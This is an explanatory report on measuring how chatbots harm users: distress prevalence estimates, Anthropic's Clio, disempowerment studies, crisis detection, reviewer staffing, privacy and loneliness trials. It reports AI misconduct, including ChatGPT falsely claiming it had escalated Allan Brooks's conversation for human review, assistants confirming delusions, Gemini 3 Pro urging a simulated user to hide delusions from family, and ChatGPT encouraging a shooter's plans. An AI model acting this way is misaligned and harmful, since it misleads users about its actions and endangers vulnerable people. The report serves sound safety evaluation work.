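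Correcting the failure count doesn't help if the classifier's findings are never included in it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic check recorded no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When nothing is flagged, the corrected figure can only be zero or negative. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the pass-or-fail check did not use these notes and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules.

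### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The newsletter Platformer noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a small percentage of them is a large number of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
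| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can show several signs and be counted in more than one row, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

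OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially as its definitions and methods improved, and said it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases. But in the announcement it didn't give recall, specificity or a margin of error, or say whether it had corrected the figures for classifier errors. Such a correction can greatly change rates this low. If 0.07% were the uncorrected share flagged by a classifier with 90% recall and 99.95% specificity, the true prevalence would be about 0.02%. The figures are good evidence that many people are in distress, but only weak evidence of the exact number.

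OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer percentages, but its user base has grown to more than a billion people a week, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the percentages were unchanged, about 700,000 people a week would now show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

More recent figures on teenagers measure time spent rather than distress. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day in ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures don't rule out distress, because a teenager can disclose a plan for suicide in much less than 15 minutes.

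### From prevalence to a failure rate

The prevalence of distress measures how many people bring a problem to the assistant, not how the assistant responds. It could rise because more people are unwell, because more people have heard that ChatGPT is easy to talk to, or because the safeguard has improved and people in distress keep coming back. To find the failure rate, a grader has to judge the replies in the relevant conversations.

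Errors in finding those conversations also distort the failure rate. In the example, wrongly flagged users and missed users both make the safeguard look better than it is. Suppose that the assistant fails 5% of the 630 flagged users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, or about 32 people. If the developer divides by all 1,629 flagged users, it gets a failure rate of 1.9%. The 70 people whom the classifier missed probably gave vaguer hints, which the assistant may also have missed. If it fails half of them, the true failure rate is 67 out of 700, or 9.5%.

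OpenAI has published only part of this calculation. It reported how far undesired replies in production traffic fell after its October 2025 update, but not the rate they fell from. For GPT-5.4, 3.7 in 100,000 replies gave unsafe help with self-harm. Dividing that by the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent gives a failure rate of about 7%. This is a crude guess, because the two figures come from different months and samples, and OpenAI may not have defined the two categories to match. A developer could get a proper estimate by grading a random sample of the relevant conversations and publishing how many it graded and how many failed.

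### Clio: summaries instead of transcripts

Classifiers count only what someone has told them to look for. Clio, a system from Anthropic, looks for patterns in conversations without a list of problems to start from, and without analysts reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. It can also record other features, such as the language.
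2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a description, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
6. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad subject such as writing and work down to requests for a dark comedy.

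Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and scored above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The generated conversations were probably easier to sort than real ones, since Claude models both wrote and read them. The researchers also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests.

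The privacy test covered 5,000 real conversations. An automated auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations as containing private information, meaning details that could identify a person or a small group. The rate fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the auditor found no private information in the final descriptions. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, so it could have missed a few leaks.

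Clio discards small groups to protect people's privacy, so it will miss a single catastrophic case. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In this mode, Clio found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, though no single conversation had broken the rules.

Clio can also show which kinds of conversation another classifier gets wrong, which an overall recall figure cannot. The researchers had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where its ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had flagged harmless advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

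### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study a harm that users may not notice. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

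- Reality distortion: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. A severe case is one in which the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an estranged parent.

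They also looked for four conditions that might make these harms more likely: attachment, dependence, vulnerability and treating the assistant as an authority.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300.

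Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. The overall rate could fall simply because more programmers started using Claude.

Some transcripts showed that harm had probably occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that conflicted with their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates a likely lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to say so. However, false alarms inflate the rates, and at rates this low they could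 outnumber the missed cases.

The margins of error account for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes by the classifier. The main check on the classifier was also lenient. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". If the classifier often confuses "moderate" with "severe", the severe rates could be quite inaccurate. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not high-precision estimates. Still, the contrast between subjects is much too large for such errors to explain easily.

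### A rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People were also discussing riskier subjects more often, but that can't fully explain the increase because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

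The people giving ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 risky ones and 500 complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes. A developer could avoid the problem with ratings by classifying a random sample of conversations every month and keeping only the totals.

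### Why approval is a poor measure of safety

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three forms. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs also got above-average ratings. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that the user's actions or value judgments had been distorted, and those signs often included regret.

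This pattern makes sense if ratings reflect what the user has noticed so far. Someone who has just heard that their neighbours really are spying on them may feel relieved and grateful. If they later realise this was false, they are unlikely to go back and change the rating. A thumbs up is therefore little evidence of safety, although a thumbs down can reveal harm that the user recognises. Only some users give ratings, and the study couldn't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

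Ratings can also affect future models, because developers use human preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the model to choose among them. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. So the scoring model did not reward such replies as users' ratings might have, but it did little to discourage them.

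### Searching for unknown faults

Users' reactions are more useful as clues to faults that nobody has thought to measure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has language models read past ChatGPT conversations and look for places where the user's mood worsens. The models then check whether something ChatGPT did wrong could explain the change, and group similar faults together.

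In one case, a user asked about an earthquake they had just felt. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and repeatedly said there was no evidence of one in the user's area. In another, it said it would work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user asked for a macro to delete some data from a spreadsheet, but the wording was ambiguous, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. That error was discovered only because the user ran the code and complained.

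Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Focusing on these conversations makes a search for violations more efficient, but still very imprecise. If 2% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, about 4% of these would, and in the other 96% the user would be upset about something else. As a check, the method reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without hints about what to look for. On a test set rated by human experts, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 models at finding faults and judging their severity.

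A search that starts with unhappy users will tend to miss faults that please people. In the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found delusions and moral verdicts, users were often enthusiastic and gave a thumbs up. To find such faults, a developer could also sample conversations in which the user becomes unusually certain or grateful, along with some chosen at random. Clio is another way to find failures. Anthropic ran it on conversations in which Claude operated a computer, soon after launching that ability in October 2024, because it didn't expect to have foreseen every risk.

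### Conversations that developers don't see

All of these estimates depend on conversations that a developer can see, store and analyse with permission. Published figures mostly describe consumer accounts. Clio's results exclude business customers and people who use Claude through the API, the interface that lets other companies build on a model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans.

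A companion app for lonely people could run on one of these models without appearing in the figures. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it keeps the results internal and excludes certain organisations whose contracts prevent it from storing their data. Even when a developer can see the messages, it may not know the user's age, which other filters the app applies or whether the user saw the reply.

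Some consumer conversations are missing too, such as the Temporary Chats that OpenAI left out of its deployment simulations. Sheahan's search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. If 10% of users opt out and are three times as likely as the rest to show signs of psychosis, a prevalence of 0.07% among the rest means 0.084% among all users. That error is smaller than the classifier's likely error, but it would grow if more people opted out.

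Failures in live conversations are almost entirely hidden from the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer receives no conversations from these copies, can't update them and can't stop users from removing their safeguards. Researchers can still use conversations that people donate, as some ChatGPT users did for the study of health advice. But people who remove a model's safeguards to plan a crime are unlikely to donate their conversations.

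## Detecting and responding when a particular user is at risk

A developer can correct its estimate of how many users are suicidal to account for its classifier's mistakes, but this doesn't help the people the classifier missed. Getting help to a user takes several steps: a classifier picks up a sign, the sign passes a threshold, the assistant responds, and in serious cases a person reads the conversation and may contact someone outside the company. The process fails some people at each step. For example, if the classifier flags 90% of those at risk, the response comes in time for 80% of the people flagged, and half of these accept the help, then 36% of the people at risk get help.

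### Signals within a conversation and across many

A single message describing a plan for suicide tonight is enough to justify a response, but delusions tend to build more slowly. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), republished from the British newspaper The Observer, describes research by the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak and colleagues in which users start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects, where the chatbot keeps validating what they say. A safeguard that offers a crisis line at moments of acute danger may never activate in such a conversation, because no single moment looks acutely dangerous.

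Weak signs can add up, though. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and that some sign, such as chatting through the night, is three times as common among them as among everyone else. Seeing it once raises the probability that a user is at risk to only about 0.45%. After five independent signs of the same strength, the odds are

$$\frac{0.0015}{0.9985}\times 3^5 \approx 0.365,$$

which is a probability of about 27%. Real signs are rarely independent. A novelist who is writing about suicide on a deadline might show all five for one harmless reason, so a system that simply multiplies them will be overconfident.

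OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warning signs into later conversations, are one way to combine evidence. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in several later conversations.

The models behind assistants also differ in how well they use a long conversation history. In a study reported by The Observer, doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls tested five models with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. Grok 4.1 often treated disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether the user was really in crisis.

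### Allan Brooks

Correctly flagging a user as at risk achieves nothing if no response follows. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), Brooks had no history of mental illness, and the episode lasted about three weeks. He stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

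With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reported that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The assistant's messages are a useful signal in themselves, because a user whose chatbot has spent days telling him he can't die is probably at risk, even though a user who merely sounds excited may be fine.

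The flags don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Brooks at the time. The technology to spot the problem seems to have existed before anyone was assigned to use it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

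When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later told him that it had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about "a deeply troubling experience". The team told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. When he objected, he got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, including files of excerpts, but was again unsuccessful.

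Both failures are easy to test for. An evaluator can have simulated users ask the assistant to report a conversation, then count how often it claims to have done so. The evaluator can also send the support team realistic reports of psychological harm and time how long each takes to reach someone who can act on it.

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the lawsuit quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context, and it has said in court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These accounts could both be true if the only response to the flags was more advice inside the chat, in which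 case a developer that counted each referral as a success would have recorded more than 100 successes.

### What an assistant can do

Possible responses range from a change the user may not notice to a visit from the police. The table shows which ones OpenAI and Anthropic have described for ChatGPT and Claude.

| Response | Where it exists | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a safer model | ChatGPT, since 2025 | A more cautious reply than the user wanted |
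| Offer a crisis line | ChatGPT, in the reply; Claude.ai, in a banner since late 2025 | Mild annoyance, or a feeling of being brushed off |
| Suggest a break | ChatGPT, during long sessions, since 2025 | An interruption |
| Human review | ChatGPT, for possible violence | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Alert a parent | ChatGPT, for teen accounts linked to a parent's | A family learns something private, or something untrue |
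| Refer to the police | ChatGPT, for imminent threats to others | Officers question or detain someone harmless |

Developers can be slow to adopt even simple responses. OpenAI's safety researchers proposed break reminders after a study with the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, reported troubling findings about heavy users. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. Waiting for better evidence makes sense when an intervention could do harm, but it is harder to justify for a break reminder, which a developer can test on a random half of long sessions and remove if it doesn't help.

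When users are at risk of harming themselves, ChatGPT mostly leaves it to them to contact others. OpenAI says that it encourages them to reach out to professionals or trusted loved ones, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. In 2025, TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quoted OpenAI's policy that reviewers could refer "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

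An adult could also nominate a trusted person in advance, whom the company may contact in an emergency. That helps only if the person knows what to do. The Observer reports that Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker, became psychotic a few months after he started using Grok. His family called paramedics and took him to several hospitals, which sent him home. The family also encouraged him to use his laptop because it was the only thing that kept him still. They already knew he was unwell, so an alert would have been useful only if it told them that his conversations with Grok might be making him worse.

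An assistant can also discourage a user from confiding in people who could help. In Nicholls's tests, Gemini 3 Pro told the simulated user to hide his delusions from his family and his psychiatrist. Google has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls says the newer model appears safer. An evaluation of this step should therefore check both whether the assistant recommends contact with others and whether it discourages it.

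### Who gets the teen protections

Alerts to parents and other teen protections apply only to users whom the company treats as teenagers. OpenAI said in January 2026 that ChatGPT would estimate age from the user's stated age, how long the account had existed, the times of day it was active and its patterns of use. If the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the teen settings, which an adult can remove by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie. Claude.ai is for adults only, so an age estimate there affects whether Anthropic closes the account.

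Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, including 10 million teenagers, and its age estimate is right for 90% of teenagers and 95% of adults. A million teenagers then get the adult version and 4.5 million adults get the teen version, so a third of the accounts in the teen version belong to adults. If the developer measures failures only in the teen version, it will count many adults and leave out a million teenagers, some of whom have given a false age to avoid the controls.

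The Youth AI Safety Institute tested accounts that were registered to teenagers, so its results show how ChatGPT behaves when it has the right age, but not how often it gets the age wrong. A developer could estimate how often this happens by asking a random sample of users to verify their age and comparing the verified ages with its own estimates, although teenagers who have lied about their age would be the least likely to agree.

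Alerts to parents also require someone to link the accounts. If the age estimate identifies 90% of teenagers, 30% of those have linked accounts and the system detects 80% of crises, parents would hear about roughly 22% of crises. The Institute's test accounts were linked, but most still produced no alert, as Chakarian (2026) reported for the Los Angeles Times in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Protections that stop at 18 also leave out many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported doing so in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), and the oldest of them are legally adults.

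### How many reviewers it takes

Human review is where the numbers become difficult. Take an invented assistant with 100 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, the same share that Platformer reported from OpenAI's estimate of suicidal intent. That is 150,000 people. A classifier with 90% recall finds 135,000 of them. With 99.9% specificity, it also flags 99,850 of the 99.85 million others, making 234,850 alerts a week. If each alert takes ten minutes to read, and each reviewer spends 30 hours a week reading, the developer needs

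$$\frac{234{,}850 \times 10}{60 \times 30} \approx 1{,}305$$

reviewers. With a billion users, about as many as ChatGPT has, it would need around 13,000.

With a higher threshold, the classifier flags a user only when its confidence score is higher. The table shows invented but plausible results for the same 100 million users.

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | False alarms a week | People missed a week | Reviewers |
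|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 99.5% | 499,250 | 7,500 | 3,565 |
| Starting point | 90% | 99.9% | 99,850 | 15,000 | 1,305 |
| High | 70% | 99.97% | 29,955 | 45,000 | 750 |
| Very high | 50% | 99.99% | 9,985 | 75,000 | 472 |

Moving from the low threshold to the starting point saves 2,260 reviewers but misses 7,500 more people a week, about three for each reviewer saved. Moving from there to the high threshold saves another 555 reviewers but misses 30,000 more people a week, or 54 for each reviewer saved. The last step misses 108 people for each reviewer saved. The ratio rises because the early steps mostly remove false alarms, while later steps increasingly exclude people who need help.

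A single threshold is the wrong design because the consequences of a mistake differ so much between responses. The assistant could offer a crisis line to everyone above the low threshold and send only those above the very high one to reviewers. This would require 472 reviewers. About 67,500 people at risk would be offered the crisis line without human review, but only 7,500 would get no response at all.

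Having too few reviewers also delays reviews. At the starting point, a team of 1,000 can read 180,000 alerts a week, which leaves about 55,000 unread. After four weeks, nearly 220,000 are waiting, and if the team reads them in the order they arrive, a new alert waits more than eight days. Reading the most urgent alerts first helps those users but leaves other alerts in the queue indefinitely.

### OpenAI's review team

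The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes this problem at OpenAI. A tiny group searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who used to do such work, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI has called the reviewers who handle threats to others "a small team". When The Observer asked about psychological harm in April 2026, the company replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards support. Relying on the model is reasonable for most users, because it answers within seconds and a reviewer can't. But a team of 50 working at the pace above could read only 9,000 alerts a week. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT, the threshold for human review would have to be extremely high.

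Both the speed and the adequacy of OpenAI's response were problems in the case of the 18-year-old accused of killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's moderation system had flagged the user's account by June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Some employees wanted to warn the authorities. The company instead closed the account, and the user continued on another one, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack (Harrison Dupré, *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed*, 2026). Court filings quoted in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) show ChatGPT encouraging the user's plans.

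This case would count as a success in response-rate statistics because the classifier worked, people read the conversation, and the company acted. But closing the account left OpenAI unable to monitor the user and did not remove the danger. It is impossible to know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack, and a rule broad enough to catch this case might also send officers to many people who write violent fiction. The second account is a clearer failure because OpenAI's policy is to find and ban a violent user's other accounts.

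### Evaluating the response

Evaluators should measure response time from the first message that should have triggered help, not from when an alert reached a reviewer. In Brooks's case, an alert may never have reached the review queue, so the second method might have recorded no response time. The average also hides the users who wait longest, and they matter most. If 95% of responses take a minute and 5% take ten days, the average is about 12 hours, which is far from what any user experienced.

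Missed cases are harder to count because the system has no record of them. They surface later in complaints, lawsuits and news reports. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* obtained complaints about ChatGPT from the US consumer regulator through a freedom of information request. The Observer counted at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases involving several companies' chatbots, and a support group called The Human Line had collected 376 further accounts from users. Sometimes another person warns the company. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), a California woman who sued OpenAI alleges that it ignored repeated warnings about her former partner, whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced while he stalked her.

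Reported cases of users in serious danger can't show how common such danger is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, but developers can still use them to test the classifier. If 50 users turn out to have been in serious danger, and the system had flagged 30 of them beforehand, its recall in that group was 60%. This estimate is useful only if the cases came to light independently of the flags, and it leaves out people who recovered quietly or died without anyone connecting their death to a chatbot. Developers should also have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, drawn more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold.

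To count wrongful interventions, the developer has to define them. One kind is a false alarm, such as an alert to a parent about a teenager who was never suicidal. Another is a correct alert that does harm, for instance when a violent parent learns from it that a child has been asking for help. Reviewers who see only the chat will miss the second kind, so the developer needs to ask the people involved what happened, and users need a way to appeal.

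The hardest part is finding out what happened to the user afterwards. Suppose 60% of flagged users show no signs of danger two weeks later. This wouldn't show that the response worked, because the classifier flagged them at one of their worst moments and many would have improved without help. Others may have stopped using the assistant, moved to a competitor or learned which words to avoid. Since withholding help from a comparison group would be wrong, the developer can instead randomly assign users to one of two responses that clinicians consider equally acceptable, such as a phone number or a button that opens a chat with a counsellor. It can then ask users who agree to follow-up whether they reached anyone.

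Outside experts can't judge any of these figures without knowing how the detection works. A member of OpenAI's own council on well-being told The Observer that the council's members don't know how the company estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died. Those who favour intervention can point out that she told only ChatGPT, and it did not alert anyone who could have helped. Critics of monitoring can reply that she might have told nobody if she had expected ChatGPT to pass on what she said.

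Users also have reason to worry about who reads their chats. They can stop OpenAI from training models on their chats, but they can't opt out of safety monitoring, as Çıtak (2025) explained in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals*. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), Cox reported from leaked documents that people were reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Although that work has a different purpose from safety review, someone deciding whether to mention suicide is unlikely to distinguish between the two.

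False alarms strengthen the objection. At the starting threshold in the example, 43% of alerts are wrong. If every alert led to a call to a relative, about 100,000 calls a week would be mistaken. Police visits would be worse, especially for people who have good reason to fear the police.

Defenders of monitoring can reasonably reply that most responses can stay inside the chat, where a mistake does little harm and nobody else learns anything about the user. The company can require the user's consent in advance before contacting a relative, and can have a trained person check the alert before any outside contact. It can also keep what it learns only briefly and bar the use of that information for training or advertising. Privacy-preserving summaries like Clio's can be used to measure trends without anyone reading individual chats, but these can't help when the company must identify a user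 to help them.

None of this settles how many people would stop confiding, and that number could decide the matter. Suppose the assistant's own replies lead 5% of people at risk to get help, and that adding outside contact raises this to 7% of those who still confide. If a share $c$ of them stop confiding and get no help elsewhere, the new policy does better only while

$$(1-c)\times 7\% > 5\%,$$

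or while fewer than about 29% fall silent. For a response that adds only half a percentage point, the limit drops to about 9%.

A developer could estimate $c$ by clearly announcing outside contact and introducing it in some randomly chosen regions before others, then comparing how often people disclose suicidal thoughts. It would also need a survey, because a drop in disclosures could mean that fewer people were suicidal. Until someone has run that comparison, the case for generous automatic help inside the chat is much stronger than the case for routinely telling others. Until then, a developer that does contact others should do so only when danger is imminent or the person has agreed to it.

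## Measuring effects on users over weeks and months

A reply can meet clinicians' standards without helping the user. In a 2026 trial, new university students texted either a chatbot or another student every day for two weeks. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more understanding and care than the human partners did, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. A grader comparing the messages would probably have preferred the chatbot's.

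Replies that look harmless individually can still do damage when they are repeated. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) therefore warns against concluding that an assistant is safe for sustained use just because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. Evaluators need to follow users over time to learn how the assistant affects them.

### Choosing what to measure and compare

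Researchers usually measure loneliness by asking people about it. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for a trial in France, uses three questions about how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer scores 1 to 3, for a total of 3 to 9. The plan also counts dinners eaten alone and meetings with friends, because someone could feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. A language model could instead estimate loneliness from a user's messages, but a user who never mentions a symptom may still have it, and Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) consider such estimates weak approximations in *Long-term Measurements*.

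Studies usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.1 SD moves the average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile, which that person might not notice. But if 10 million of an assistant's 100 million users were severely lonely, the same increase in everyone's score would make about 1.9 million more users severely lonely.

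The comparison group determines what a study can show. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no chatbot shows the effect of having one, while comparing two versions of a chatbot shows only the effect of the difference between them. Some studies have no comparison group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That drop alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, since some of them would have felt less lonely anyway.

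A study's length can also change its result. One 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's account of the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). Daily conversations for a week had similar benefits. The students who texted a chatbot for two weeks also felt better right after each conversation, but they did not become less lonely over the two weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

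Finally, researchers have to decide on a dose, such as ten minutes a day, and find out how much of it people actually take. Suppose that 60% of the people told to talk to a chatbot do so, and 10% of the comparison group do so anyway. If being told to use the chatbot raises average loneliness by 0.05 SD, the effect on those who used it because they were told to is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.6-0.1} = 0.1 \text{ SD}.$$

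This assumes that the instruction affects loneliness only by changing who uses the chatbot.

### What trials, panels and usage logs can show

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a chatbot causes a change, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that trials usually last only weeks, people drop out, and participants who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently.

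A panel surveys the same people repeatedly and can run for much longer. With loneliness $L$ and chatbot use $U$ measured at each survey $t$, researchers can estimate two relationships:

$$L_{t+1} = a + bL_t + cU_t$$

$$U_{t+1} = d + eU_t + fL_t$$

If $c$ is positive, people who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier at the next survey than their earlier loneliness would predict. If $f$ is positive, lonelier people tend to use chatbots more later. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn found both patterns in a 12-month panel of adults in four English-speaking countries. Their study was published in *Psychological Science* and is described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). The panel had more than 2,000 members, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website.

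Unlike a single survey, a panel of this kind can show which change tends to come first, but something else could still cause both changes. A person who loses a job in March may start talking to a chatbot that month and become lonelier over the summer as they lose touch with colleagues, even if the chatbot has no effect on their loneliness.

Usage logs record what people did, which may differ from what they remember. In a trial described below, people who had given up AI for two weeks afterwards reported using it much less than the comparison group did. Logs from those who agreed to share them showed no significant difference between the groups. Researchers can learn little about wellbeing from logs unless they combine them with surveys. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of conversations from more than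 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to fictional characters. People with few friends who used it to make virtual ones had poor wellbeing, but their wellbeing may have been poor before they started.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A trial with the MIT Media Lab led OpenAI's safety researchers to propose break reminders. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine versions of a four-week task. Each version paired one way the chatbot communicated (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject). Participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use,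 meaning use that the person struggles to control.

In the revised paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The conversations did differ between conditions, so a change visible in transcripts may have little effect on users. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

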